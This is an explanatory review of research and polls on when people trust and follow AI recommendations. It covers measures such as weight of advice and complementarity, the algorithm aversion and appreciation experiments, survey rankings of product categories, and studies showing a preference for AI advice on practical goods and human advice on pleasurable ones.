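# Trust in AI Recommendations: Why It Differs by Kind of Decision, and How People and AI Can Decide Better Together

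## What do trust, reliance and complementarity mean, and how are they measured?

AI advice, or an AI recommendation, is an option, forecast or judgement that an AI system offers to a person who can still decide otherwise. A chatbot that suggests a laptop gives AI advice, and so does software that marks a possible tumour on a scan for a radiologist. People take such advice more readily for some decisions than for others. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many surveys and experiments to find out why, and whether the advice improves people's decisions. Their results are easy to misread unless the reader distinguishes a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

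Suppose a woman consults a chatbot three times. First it recommends a laptop. She believes the comparison behind the recommendation is sound, and she buys it. Next it recommends a film. She doubts that a chatbot can know her taste, but it is late and she puts the film on anyway. Then it recommends a different drug for her blood pressure. She thinks the suggestion is probably right, but she stays on the old drug.

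Her trust is her belief that the advice is good enough to act on, and researchers usually measure it by asking her. Her reliance is whether, or how far, her decision moves towards the advice. Her trust and reliance matched for the laptop, but she relied on the film advice without trusting it much, and she trusted the treatment advice without relying on it. A survey would have counted the treatment recommendation as a success for AI advice, even though it didn't change her prescription.

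The choices also differ in kind. A laptop is mostly a utilitarian good, which people value for its practical function, while a film is a hedonic good, which they value for pleasure. Choosing a treatment raises the issue of personalization, the perceived need for a decision to account for an individual's circumstances or tastes.

### Asking people, and watching them

Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) use a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Trust is a state of mind under both definitions, so researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. Participants mark how far they agree with a statement such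 as "I trust the agent", or rate their confidence in a forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

Trust scales are easy to administer and can be used for decisions that would be unethical to stage in an experiment, but they predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust scale followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of .425. The scale therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in who followed the advice. Some low scorers checked the evidence themselves. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Love and colleagues cite one experiment that found a strong relationship between ratings and behaviour, and others in which the two diverged so much that one team coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

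Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself, since the advice may be wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers that measured these errors directly, and they argue that trust ratings cannot reveal them. Agreement with the AI cannot either, because a participant who copies every answer from an AI that is right 73% of the time agrees with it perfectly but over-relies on it in 27 cases out of 100. To see whether advice improved or worsened a participant's answer, an experimenter needs the answers from both before and after the advice, which 20 of the 22 papers collected. Twenty of the 22 papers also recruited novices, so their findings are weaker evidence about doctors or managers.

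Another common measure is a choice between a human forecaster and an algorithm. When nothing depends on the choice, as in a survey, it is closer to a statement of trust; when it determines the participant's pay, it is a form of reliance. A choice is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but as Love and colleagues point out, it forces people to pick one side. Someone who slightly prefers the algorithm looks identical to someone who would never consult a human again. Who the human is also matters a great deal, because choosing an algorithm over a stranger is different from choosing it over oneself.

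### Weight of advice

Numerical estimates allow something finer. In the standard design, the judge–advisor system, a participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that she travels:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

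Suppose the woman with the new laptop wants to sell the old one. She guesses that it will fetch $100, the chatbot estimates $140, and she settles on $120. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20/40 = 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at $100 and 1 if she had moved to $140. A final estimate of $150 would give 1.25, and one of $90 would give −0.25. Values below 0 or above 1 are rare, perhaps less than 5% of cases according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), and researchers often trim them to 0 or 1. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so those cases have no weight.

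If the adviser is about as good as the participant and the two err independently, a weight of 0.5 is a good policy because their errors partly cancel. If the old laptop sells for $125, the woman's first guess was $25 too low and the chatbot's was $15 too high, but their average is only $5 too low. People generally move less than halfway towards the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants shifted 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded good. A weight of 0.35 for an algorithm is therefore not necessarily a sign of distrust, because people give about the same weight to advice from other people.

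The average weight can also mislead. A participant who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3, though she never compromises. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, sorted more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies into declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption fairly uncommon, but the mix varied a lot, and in some studies people declined more often than they compromised.

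### Augmentation and complementarity

The measures so far describe how a person treats advice. Whether the person and the AI do well together is a separate matter, and here there are two standards. Augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, means that the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) expresses this as a pair of conditions, where each Pr is the probability of a correct answer:

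$$\Pr(\text{pair}) > \Pr(\text{person}) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(\text{pair}) > \Pr(\text{AI})$$

Augmentation needs only the left-hand condition.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time. This is augmentation, because they did 14 points better than people alone, but not complementarity, because they did 4 points worse than the AI alone.

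Complementarity is the harder test. A participant who simply copied the AI would have scored 73%, 18 points more than people scored alone. To beat the AI, a participant has to depart from its advice, and in a two-way choice each departure either corrects an AI error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The pair does better than the AI only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. With the hotel reviews, the new errors outnumbered the corrections by about 4 in every 100 reviews.

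Augmentation is still reasonable to measure where law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision, since the AI can't be used alone. But many experiments measure nothing else. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone. On average, the pairs beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results with an AI-alone score, they fell about a third of a standard deviation short of the better of the person or the AI. Results varied very widely around both averages, depending on conditions such as whether the person or the AI was better alone.

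### Two experiments that seem to disagree

The experimental history goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that statistical formulas outperformed human judges. Clinicians did not believe him. For decades afterwards, researchers largely assumed that people dislike algorithms, often based on anecdotes like this one.

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's advice or decision to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is as good or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the idea its name and an experimental basis. In its opening study, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted how well real past applicants had gone on to do. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. First, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result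 each time. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus for the next ten applicants.

The model was the better bet in every condition of all five studies. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the admissions task, and 90–97% more when ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Confidence in the model was also lower among those who had watched it. In the opening study, the control group rated their confidence in the model 3.04 out of 5, against 2.49 for those who had watched only the model. People's confidence in themselves hardly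 changed when they saw their own mistakes. The effect held when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so vanity cannot fully explain it.

"Abandoned" is a fair word for the admissions task, but perhaps too strong for the airline one. The largest study had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to give a perfect answer, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Expectations were also far too high. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked 6 correctly.

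Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looks like the reverse. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to the same advice when people are told it comes from an algorithm. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number either to other people or to an algorithm. When 202 people guessed from a photograph how heavy a man was, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting where songs would land on the pop chart, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another. The researchers also asked 119 academics, many of them from the field, to predict the attraction result, and they expected aversion.

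Algorithm appreciation had limits. On the airline task, 88% picked the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% picked it over themselves. A group of 70 national-security professionals discounted advice from any source, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants. In a further experiment, the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and the human adviser was one person picked at random. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm (0.34) than to the person (0.24), but they under-relied on both, since the most accurate weights would have been close to 1 for the algorithm and about 0.5 for the person.

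Logg and colleagues point to one difference that could reconcile the two papers. Their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and in the 2015 studies the people who had not watched the model either preferred it or were indifferent. On this reading, people become averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This helps, but it doesn't explain why, on the same airline task and with no feedback in either experiment, the 2015 participants were indifferent between the model and their own judgment while two-thirds of Logg's chose the algorithm. Neither paper used anything that most people would now call AI, and researchers have since used meta-analyses to work out how far the results carry over. The woman with the chatbot fits neither experiment well, because she has probably seen it make mistakes, yet she bought the laptop and refused the drug.

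## For which choices do people say they would trust AI advice?

Many people, like the woman who bought the laptop and refused the drug, trust AI advice more on electronics than on medicine. In May 2026 the polling company Ipsos published *If you trust AI recommendations generally, you trust them for most things*, a poll of Americans about AI recommendations for a range of products and services. Every age group trusted AI most for electronics. Younger people were generally more trusting than older ones, but all ages were about equally sceptical of AI advice on medical procedures and over-the-counter medicines. Men were more trusting than women on every item. Political party made little difference, though Democrats trusted AI somewhat more for electronics and entertainment.

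Ipsos took its title from a different result, that the categories differed only modestly. Its simplest reading of the data is that people who trust AI recommendations "trust them for… whatever". Both results can be true. If electronics beat every other product by two points in each age group, they would top every list, but the lead would hardly matter. The size of the gap therefore matters as much as the order, and it varies a lot from poll to poll.

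These polls measure trust, not reliance.

### Which categories come first

Electronics leads by the widest margin in Contentsquare's *AI is Reshaping Online Shopping* (2025), a survey by a company that sells website analytics. The polling company YouGov asked a nationally representative sample of US adults what they would consider using AI to help them shop for. The consultancy Gartner (2026) asked where people would let AI narrow their choices. In Russia, the research agency NAFI asked which AI recommendations people trust, and the newspaper Kommersant covered the results in *ИИ раздает пользователям советы* ("AI hands out advice to users"). Matador Network's *Consumers Trust AI to Plan Travel More than Any Other Task* reports a travel publisher's survey in which respondents rated their trust in six uses of AI from 1 to 5.

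| Survey | What the figures count | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Contentsquare, 1,300 US consumers, November 2025 | Prefer AI guidance | Electronics 55%, travel 38%, telecoms 36%, lifestyle and household goods 28–34%, financial services 24%, cars 23% |
| YouGov, 1,414 US adults, about mid-2025 | Would consider AI help with shopping | Electronics 21%, clothing 20%, groceries and household essentials 19%, travel 18%, pets 12%, cars 12%, finances 9% |
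| Gartner, 322 US consumers, January 2026 | Would let AI narrow the choices | Household supplies 31%, personal electronics 28% |
| NAFI, in Kommersant, Russia | Trust AI recommendations | Entertainment or clothing about 20%, travel 12%, finance, groceries, medical services and choosing a school 7%; no category at all 22% |
| Matador Network, over 1,000 consumers, early 2026 | Trust of 4 or 5 out of 5 | Travel 36%, shopping 33.6%, explaining things 33.2%, writing for work 18.8%, health 16.9%, problems in life 15.9% |

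The five surveys put four different categories first, but they disagree less than that suggests. In Gartner's survey, household supplies lead electronics by only three points. This is effectively a tie, since with 322 respondents, sampling error alone is about five points either way on each figure. Gartner's result still conflicts with Contentsquare's, where electronics lead household goods by more than 20 points. A lead that large would have shown up even in Gartner's small sample.

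Travel beat shopping by 2.4 points in Matador's survey, which is close to a tie. The survey listed shopping as a single item, with no separate option for electronics, so its results don't show whether people would trust AI more to choose a laptop than a lipstick. Matador also operates GuideGeek, an AI travel planner, and calls the respondents "travel consumers" in the heading over its results. People who travel a lot may well rate AI travel planning more highly than other people do.

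The Russian result is harder to explain away. Entertainment and clothing are matters of taste, and in Russia they were nearly three times as popular as finance or medical services. Kommersant gives no figure for electronics, which may have ranked low or not been an option. One commentator in the article, the head of an online school, groups electronics with entertainment and clothing as purchases where a mistake costs little, but that is his own view. Groceries are the oddest item, at the bottom in Russia, level with medical services, but two points from the top in YouGov's American poll. Without the question or the sample size, it's impossible to tell whether Russians see groceries differently or NAFI asked about them differently.

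In YouGov's poll, only 21% of Americans said they would consider using AI to shop for electronics, the category chosen most often. Only 13% said they mostly or completely trusted AI shopping assistants, compared with 53% for personal recommendations, and 41% did not trust the assistants at all.

### Information, a shortlist or a purchase

Part of the trouble is that "AI guidance" can mean very different amounts of help. Someone shopping for a laptop may want a chatbot to give her information, such as what the processor does or how prices compare. She may want it to shortlist three laptops out of 200. Or she may want it to pick one and pay, in which case the AI is no longer advising her because she has handed over the decision.

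Gartner asked about both shortlists and purchases, so the two can be compared fairly directly. It found that 31% would let AI narrow the choice of household supplies and 28% the choice of electronics. Willingness to let AI make the purchase peaked at 11%, in lower-stakes categories such as personal care and household supplies. The gap between shortlisting and purchasing was therefore about 20 points, compared with three points between shortlisting household supplies and shortlisting electronics.

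In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,287 US adults which retail tasks they would trust AI with. The answers fell steadily as the AI took on more:

- comparing prices: 65%
- finding items in a shop or online: 59%
- recommending products, or suggesting personal deals: 44% each
- handling customer-service problems: 35%
- placing orders: 14%

Although 65% of the same people would let AI compare prices, only 26% said they trusted AI in retail in general, perhaps because the general question brings the riskier uses to mind. Trust in AI to compare prices was higher among Generation X (75%) and baby boomers (66%) than among Generation Z (51%). But 20% of Generation Z were in favour of letting it place orders, compared with 12% of boomers. The common claim that young people trust AI more was therefore true of placing orders in this poll, but not of comparing prices.

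The pattern also holds outside the United States, though at very different levels. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 7,954 people in 15 markets, all of whom already knew of AI tools, so the figures probably overstate what the general public would accept. Of these, 27% had used AI to research products and another 43% would consider it. Only 9% had let AI buy something automatically, another 24% would consider it, and 52% ruled it out. In China, 90% had used or would consider AI for research and 66% for automatic purchases, compared with 51% and 16% in Japan. The gap between the two countries is larger than the gap between electronics and finance in any of the American polls. Far more people were open to automatic purchases than had made them. Even in China, only 21% had done so.

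Price matters too. In February 2026 Ipsos surveyed 557 Americans who said they would let an AI buy things for them depending on the product or the cost, and asked how much it could spend. Of these, 22% chose under $10, 26% chose $10–49, 23% chose $50–99, 16% chose $100–249, and 8% chose $250 or more. Wilson concludes that 48% would allow purchases under $50, but that seems to be a misreading. The brackets look like upper limits, since a person who would trust an AI with $200 would presumably trust it with $5. If so, nearly everyone in the group would allow a very cheap purchase, and about half would allow one of $50 or more. On either reading, few would allow a purchase of $250 or more.

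Electronics rank high when people are asked about advice, but they are usually too expensive for people to delegate buying them. Few people need advice about washing-up liquid, but many would be happy never to think about buying it again. In a poll by the media agency Croud, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), people were most comfortable delegating purchases of groceries and household essentials. A survey that mixes advice with delegation can rank either category first.

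### How the question changes the answer

Croud's poll also shows how much wording can change a result. Its headline was that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the transaction. Other companies have asked similar questions. The trade magazine Chain Store Age reported polls by the marketing company Quad and the coupon site CouponFollow in separate articles, and Practical Ecommerce reported figures from Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops. All the polls below are of US consumers.

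| What respondents agreed to | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Would allow AI to buy something without approving that transaction | 69% | Croud, in ConsumerAffairs |
| Feel comfortable letting AI make purchases for them | 45% | CouponFollow, in Chain Store Age |
| Trust AI agents to make everyday purchases | 39% | Quad, in Chain Store Age |
| Would be willing to let an AI agent complete a purchase | 30% | Contentsquare |
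| Are comfortable with AI placing orders | 14% | YouGov |
| Would let AI make the purchase decision, in the most favourable category | 11% | Gartner |
| Are fully comfortable with AI completing a transaction | 8% | Omnisend, in Practical Ecommerce |

Americans' views probably don't differ this much from one sample to the next. Croud set a very low bar, because someone who would let an AI reorder toothpaste once counts as a yes, while Omnisend counted only people who were *fully* comfortable. Conditions matter as well. In a survey reported by TechRadar, two-thirds of respondents refused to let AI buy for them even if it found better deals, almost the reverse of Croud's result. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that completes a purchase and pays, even with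 spending limits they had set themselves.

Survey sponsors can get the answer they want without falsifying anything, because they choose the question. Matador, which has an AI travel planner, found that travel advice was the most trusted use of AI. Biesiada reported in the trade publication Travel Weekly on a poll by Andrew Harper, a luxury-travel company with human advisers. Of the 500 Americans polled, all with household incomes of at least $100,000, 78% agreed that itineraries from "trusted travel advisors" are more accurate than AI ones. The word "trusted" strongly favors the human advisers, because respondents are comparing an adviser they already trust with a machine they may not.

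Answers to medical questions depend just as much on wording. In Matador's survey, 16.9% had high trust in AI to advise on health. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* found that 44% of 1,043 Americans trusted AI in healthcare in 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The two figures may both be right, because "AI in healthcare" could include software that books appointments. On money, YouGov found that 9% would consider AI help with their finances, and Contentsquare found that 24% preferred AI guidance on financial services. But Ipsos (2026) found that about one in three Americans would consider AI recommendations on credit cards, insurance or stocks very or completely trustworthy. Trust fell considerably when the AI tool had access to their accounts, which again reflects the difference between advising and acting.

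### Decisions that other people make about you

The woman can ignore a chatbot's advice about her blood pressure, but an applicant can't ignore an AI's decision to reject their loan. Polls about hiring or parole therefore measure how much authority people would give AI over others and themselves, rather than how much they trust its advice.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults from July and August 2026. It asked what part AI should play in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part. More people would let AI help without making the final call, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. The sample was not random,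 though the researchers set quotas and weighted the results to match the population. The sampling method probably doesn't explain why so few people would let AI decide, especially as 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool.

Trust can vary much less between tasks when a human uses the AI. In July 2026 Ipsos (2026) asked Americans whether they would trust humans, AI, or humans using AI to do 11 tasks, and respondents could choose more than one answer. They trusted AI alone most with advertising content (31%) and business data (30%). For planning holidays the figure was 25%, for reading medical test results 18%, for screening job applicants 16%, and for air traffic control 8%. Humans using AI were trusted by 33% for both holidays and medical results, and by 29% for job applicants. Most of the figures had barely changed since Ipsos asked the same question a year earlier.

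The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Of the respondents, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Most therefore valued a human reader for more than accuracy. The fake-review experiment suggests that adding a human would not necessarily make the reading better.

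### Is it really about technical products?

Neither technical detail, nor abundant options, nor large amounts of data fully explains which choices people trust AI with. Contentsquare attributes its ranking to AI doing well in areas with "technical details or abundant options". But a car has as many specifications as a laptop, and cars came last in Contentsquare's survey at 23% and near the bottom of YouGov's at 12%. Clothing has few technical details, yet it was one point behind electronics in YouGov's poll. "Abundant options" fits clothing and travel better, but it fits cars and insurance too. In a national survey reported by MediaWell, Americans were more open to AI for heavy data analysis, such as weather forecasting, than for personal matters such as religion or matchmaking. However, finance also involves a great deal of data and still ranks low.

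Laptops and cars differ in price, risk, how often people buy them and how easily they can return them. The surveys vary all of these at once, so they cannot show which one matters, whereas experiments that change one feature at a time can. The American surveys support only the claim that electronics are at or near the top when people think about advice. The size of the lead over the runner-up is uncertain, at 17 points in Contentsquare's survey and one point in YouGov's. No survey outside the US with a comparable question shows the same thing.

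The bottom of the ranking is more consistent across surveys. Finance is last or nearly last in both American surveys that listed it, and it shares last place in Russia with medical services. The share for electronics is about 2.3 times the share for finance in both Contentsquare's and YouGov's figures, even though Contentsquare's percentages are more than twice as high as YouGov's. Scepticism may be easing, however. Gallup found in both 2023 and 2026 that Americans thought AI did worse than people on every task it asked about, but the share who thought so fell by six points for financial advice and five for medical advice.

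Many people ask AI about health despite low trust in its advice. A study by the health-research organisation KFF, reported by Good Morning America in 2026, found that 29% of Americans used AI at least monthly for health information, up from 17% in 2024. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that one in three Americans had talked to a chatbot instead of a doctor about a medical question. El.kz's *Yandex ads study* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,800 people in Kazakhstan. Their most common AI product searches over the previous three months were for medicines, vitamins and supplements (39%), ahead of clothing (32%) and appliances and electronics (30%).

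## Do people prefer AI advice for practical products and human advice for pleasurable ones?

*When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations* (Longoni and Cian, 2020) summarises a series of experiments that kept a product the same and changed only what the buyer wanted from it. The two marketing researchers found that people favour an AI recommender when they care about a product's utilitarian qualities, such as how well it works, and a human when they care about its hedonic qualities, such as how it tastes or feels. They call this the word-of-machine effect, a play on "word of mouth". They published the experiments in the *Journal of Marketing* (online in 2020, in print in 2022). More than 3,000 people took part in the ten experiments, according to a press release from the Darden School of Business, where Cian teaches.

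### One product, two goals

The clearest example is a study in which, according to the Darden School of Business, researchers asked people to imagine a property investment. They prompted some participants to think about the properties in practical terms and others to think about how much fun it would be to live there. A realtor's "proprietary algorithm" had supposedly picked one property, and a human realtor had picked another. Of the participants with the practical goal, 60% chose the algorithm's pick, compared with 24% of those with the fun goal.

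Participants preferred human advice for the fun goal more strongly than they preferred the algorithm for the practical one. The algorithm got 60% of the choices for the practical goal, 10 points above an even split, and 24% for the fun one, 26 points below it.

In the property experiment, the goal changed while the type of purchase and the two advisers stayed the same, so the goal is the most likely cause of the difference in preference. This is better evidence than a comparison of laptops with perfume, which differ in price and in many other ways. The business publication Raconteur reports the same pattern for haircare, food and clothing. Most participants took the AI's recommendation when they focused on practical attributes and the human's when they focused on qualities such as style, taste or scent.

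It also follows that the same product can be "utilitarian" or "hedonic" depending on what the buyer cares about. People might choose even a doormat for how well it catches dirt or for how it looks. In another of Longoni and Cian's experiments, people imagined buying a winter coat and rated how much they cared about functional attributes, such as breathability, and experiential ones, such as the type of fabric. The more they cared about function, the more they preferred AI help. This is weaker evidence than the property experiment because the researchers measured people's priorities without changing them, and people who care about breathability may also just like technology more. But it suggests that the preference changes gradually with people's priorities.

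Some of the experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Longoni and Cian asked participants to choose based only on functional attributes or only on experiential ones, but someone buying a flat usually wants both a sensible price and a nice view. Such a buyer would presumably fall between the two groups.

### The belief behind the preference

Longoni and Cian explain the effect with a lay belief, an assumption that ordinary people make without having tested it. The belief is that AI is better than people at judging functional qualities and worse at judging sensory ones.

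Suppose the woman who bought the laptop now needs a winter coat for walking to work. Warmth and breathability matter most for that, and she assumes software can compare them better than a shop assistant can, so she asks the software. A month later she wants a coat for a wedding. Now she cares about how it looks and feels, and she assumes that something that has never worn a coat can't judge that, so she asks the shop assistant. Her opinion of the software hasn't changed, but she now needs a different kind of competence.

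The researchers also tested the belief with chocolate cake. Participants ate one of two identical cakes. An AI chocolatier had supposedly selected the ingredients of one, and a human chocolatier those of the other. People rated the AI's cake as less tasty but healthier. This is hard to explain as general algorithm aversion, because people who simply disliked AI would have rated its cake lower on both taste and healthiness.

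If people's beliefs about AI's competence cause the effect, weakening those beliefs should shrink it. When Longoni and Cian asked people to consider the opposite of what they initially believed, the effect did get smaller. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly, but the result is consistent with the explanation.

### Unique preferences and human helpers

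When participants wanted a recommendation that matched their own unique preferences, they preferred a human even for a practical purchase. Longoni and Cian conclude that companies can rely on AI if their customers are happy with "one size fits all" recommendations, but should use people if their customers want personal ones. This may be surprising, since systems like Netflix's are designed to personalize recommendations. It is an early sign that personalization matters separately from practicality.

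The preference for human advice on pleasurable products disappeared when the AI assisted a human. Participants in one experiment learned that an AI had narrowed down a range of chocolate bars and a human chocolatier had made the final recommendation. Those who wanted pleasure from the chocolate trusted this combination about as much as a human working alone. Bowers (2022) describes the experiment differently in *When Algorithms Recommend Products, Do You Listen?*, an article on the University of Virginia's news site, where the chocolatier oversaw an AI recipe. In both accounts, a person has some control over what the customer gets.

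Longoni told Raconteur that involving a human makes people like AI advice as much as human advice, but not more. A perfume shop that keeps a human involved could therefore use AI to cut the cost of its advice without putting customers off, but it shouldn't expect them to prefer that advice to a good sales assistant's.

### Later experiments with the same product

Two later teams also kept the product the same and varied the goal. Wien and Peluso (2021), in *Influence of human versus AI recommenders*, asked 177 people from the US and elsewhere on an online work platform to imagine buying a laptop for either work or entertainment. Each participant saw a recommendation from another consumer or an AI and rated the laptop from 1 to 7. Park and Son (2025), in *AI recommendation vs. crowdsourced recommendation vs. travel expert recommendation*, showed 551 people an email advert for one New York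 hotel, presented as a place for either a business trip or a romantic one. The recommendation came from an AI, a travel expert or a crowd of other travellers, and participants rated the advert, also from 1 to 7.

| Product | Who recommended it | Practical goal | Pleasure goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (Wien and Peluso) | AI | 5.46 | 5.10 |
| Laptop | Another consumer | 5.50 | 5.80 |
| Hotel (Park and Son) | AI | 5.43 | 5.15 |
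| Hotel | Travel expert | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Hotel | Crowd of travellers | 5.25 | 5.55 |

The AI scored lower in both experiments when the goal was pleasure, as Longoni and Cian would predict. For the entertainment laptop, it trailed the other consumer by 0.70 points, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect. But the AI had almost no advantage when the goal was practical. It was 0.04 points behind the other consumer for the work laptop and 0.07 points ahead of the travel expert for the business trip.

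The advantage for human advice was less clear for the romantic hotel. The crowd scored 0.40 points higher than the AI, but the expert scored only 0.10 higher. In an earlier experiment by Park and Son, in which 450 people saw an advert for a romantic hotel in Rhode Island, the expert scored 0.50 higher than the AI. It's not obvious why the expert's lead shrank so much.

The statistical support is also weak. In both same-product experiments, the test of whether the goal changed people's response to the recommender gave a p-value of .05, so a result at least this strong would turn up about one time in 20 if the goal made no difference. In the hotel experiment, the combination of goal and recommender explained about 1% of the variation in ratings. Park and Son advise travel companies to use AI recommendations for business trips and not for romantic ones, which is strong advice to base on such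 a small effect.

Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement with the property experiment. Participants there had to choose between AI and human recommenders, however slight their preference, whereas Wien and Peluso's participants saw only one recommender. A small average preference for AI could produce a 60–40 split in the first design and almost no difference in the second. Attitudes to a laptop or an advert are also only an indirect measure of whether people follow a recommendation.

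### Notebooks, headsets and very good experts

*The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions to Products* (Mazzù, Andria and colleagues, 2025) used a related distinction from marketing. Buyers can judge a *search product* from the available facts before they buy it, but they have to use an *experience product* to judge it. The study used a notebook computer as the search product and a virtual-reality headset as the experience product. This distinction overlaps with the one between utilitarian and hedonic products but isn't the same. A mattress, for example, is utilitarian, but people have to sleep on it to know whether it's good.

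In the first experiment, 485 people saw a notebook or a headset recommended by either an AI or industry experts. They rated the AI as more transparent than the experts for the notebook (4.83 against 4.30 out of 7), but not significantly so for the headset. People who found the recommender more transparent tended to find it more credible, and those who found it more credible tended to have a stronger intention to follow the recommendation. Across both products, the average intention was 4.44 for the AI and 4.19 for the experts. The paper gives a p-value of .009 for this difference, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about .04, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

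The notebook and the headset would both count as electronics in a survey, yet the AI had an advantage for only one of them. A result for a whole category may therefore not hold for every product in it. However, the experiment changed the product as well as the kind of product, so, as with comparing laptops and perfume, we can't tell which difference caused the result. The adverts also gave different kinds of information: the notebook's listed a 13.3-inch screen and 8 GB of memory, while the headset's listed "cutting-edge technology: yes". People may find an AI's recommendation easier to understand when it includes numbers.

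The AI's lead also depended on how expert the human was. In a second experiment, with 247 people, Mazzù and colleagues replaced the ordinary experts with a "super expert" who had over 30 years' experience and numerous awards. Participants were now more inclined to follow the human (5.04) than the AI (4.39). They found the super expert clearly more transparent for the headset, but the difference for the notebook was not significant. A third experiment, with 293 people, included the same AI and super expert, but the AI scored higher, 5.64 to 5.19. The AI's score had risen by 1.25 points even though the researchers reused the adverts. The groups of participants evidently differed by more than most of the effects under study, so any single comparison deserves caution.

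The third experiment also tested a combination of the super expert and the AI. For the notebook, people were less inclined to follow the combination (4.93) than the AI alone (5.90). For the headset, they were about as inclined to follow the combination as either one alone. These results seem to contradict the chocolate experiment, but two differences may explain why. Longoni and Cian found that a human helped with a pleasurable product, where people doubt AI. A notebook buyer who already thinks the AI is competent has less to gain from a human. The roles were also clearer with the chocolate, where the AI made a shortlist and the chocolatier made the decision. Mazzù and colleagues told participants only that the AI's recommendation also drew on an expert's knowledge, and they suspect that people found this confusing.

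One result fits poorly with the exception about unique preferences. Mazzù and colleagues described both the AI and the experts as recommending a product "as well matched as possible to customer preferences", and the AI still did well for the notebook. Perhaps people read "customer preferences" as an average of many customers, and turn away from AI only when the recommendation has to suit them in particular.

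The effect may extend beyond advice to product design. *The influence of perceived design source (AI vs. human)* (2026) reports a study of how Chinese consumers reacted to products they believed an AI or a person had designed. When they believed an AI had designed a product, they were less inclined to buy it if it was pleasurable and more inclined if it was practical. Believing that a person had designed it had the opposite effects.

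### Competence, or a mind to understand?

Wien and Peluso doubt that the belief about competence fully explains this preference, and offer another explanation. When a person recommends headphones for listening to music, the buyer tries to imagine what that person thinks and feels about them, which psychologists call mentalizing. This helps the buyer picture using the headphones herself, which makes her more likely to want them. Most people don't think of an AI as having a mind, so they don't try to imagine its thoughts and feelings. When the headphones are for blocking out noise at work, the buyer doesn't need to imagine anyone's feelings, so a human recommender has no advantage over an AI.

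The team tested this on 195 people. For headphones meant for entertainment, participants said they understood a human recommender's thoughts and feelings better than an AI's. For headphones meant for work, the difference was not significant. People who felt they understood the recommender also found the recommendation more relevant to themselves and were keener to buy. The researchers measured these steps but did not manipulate them separately, so their order is partly assumed. In a third experiment, with smartphones, they made the AI more humanlike, and its recommendations became more effective for pleasurable uses.

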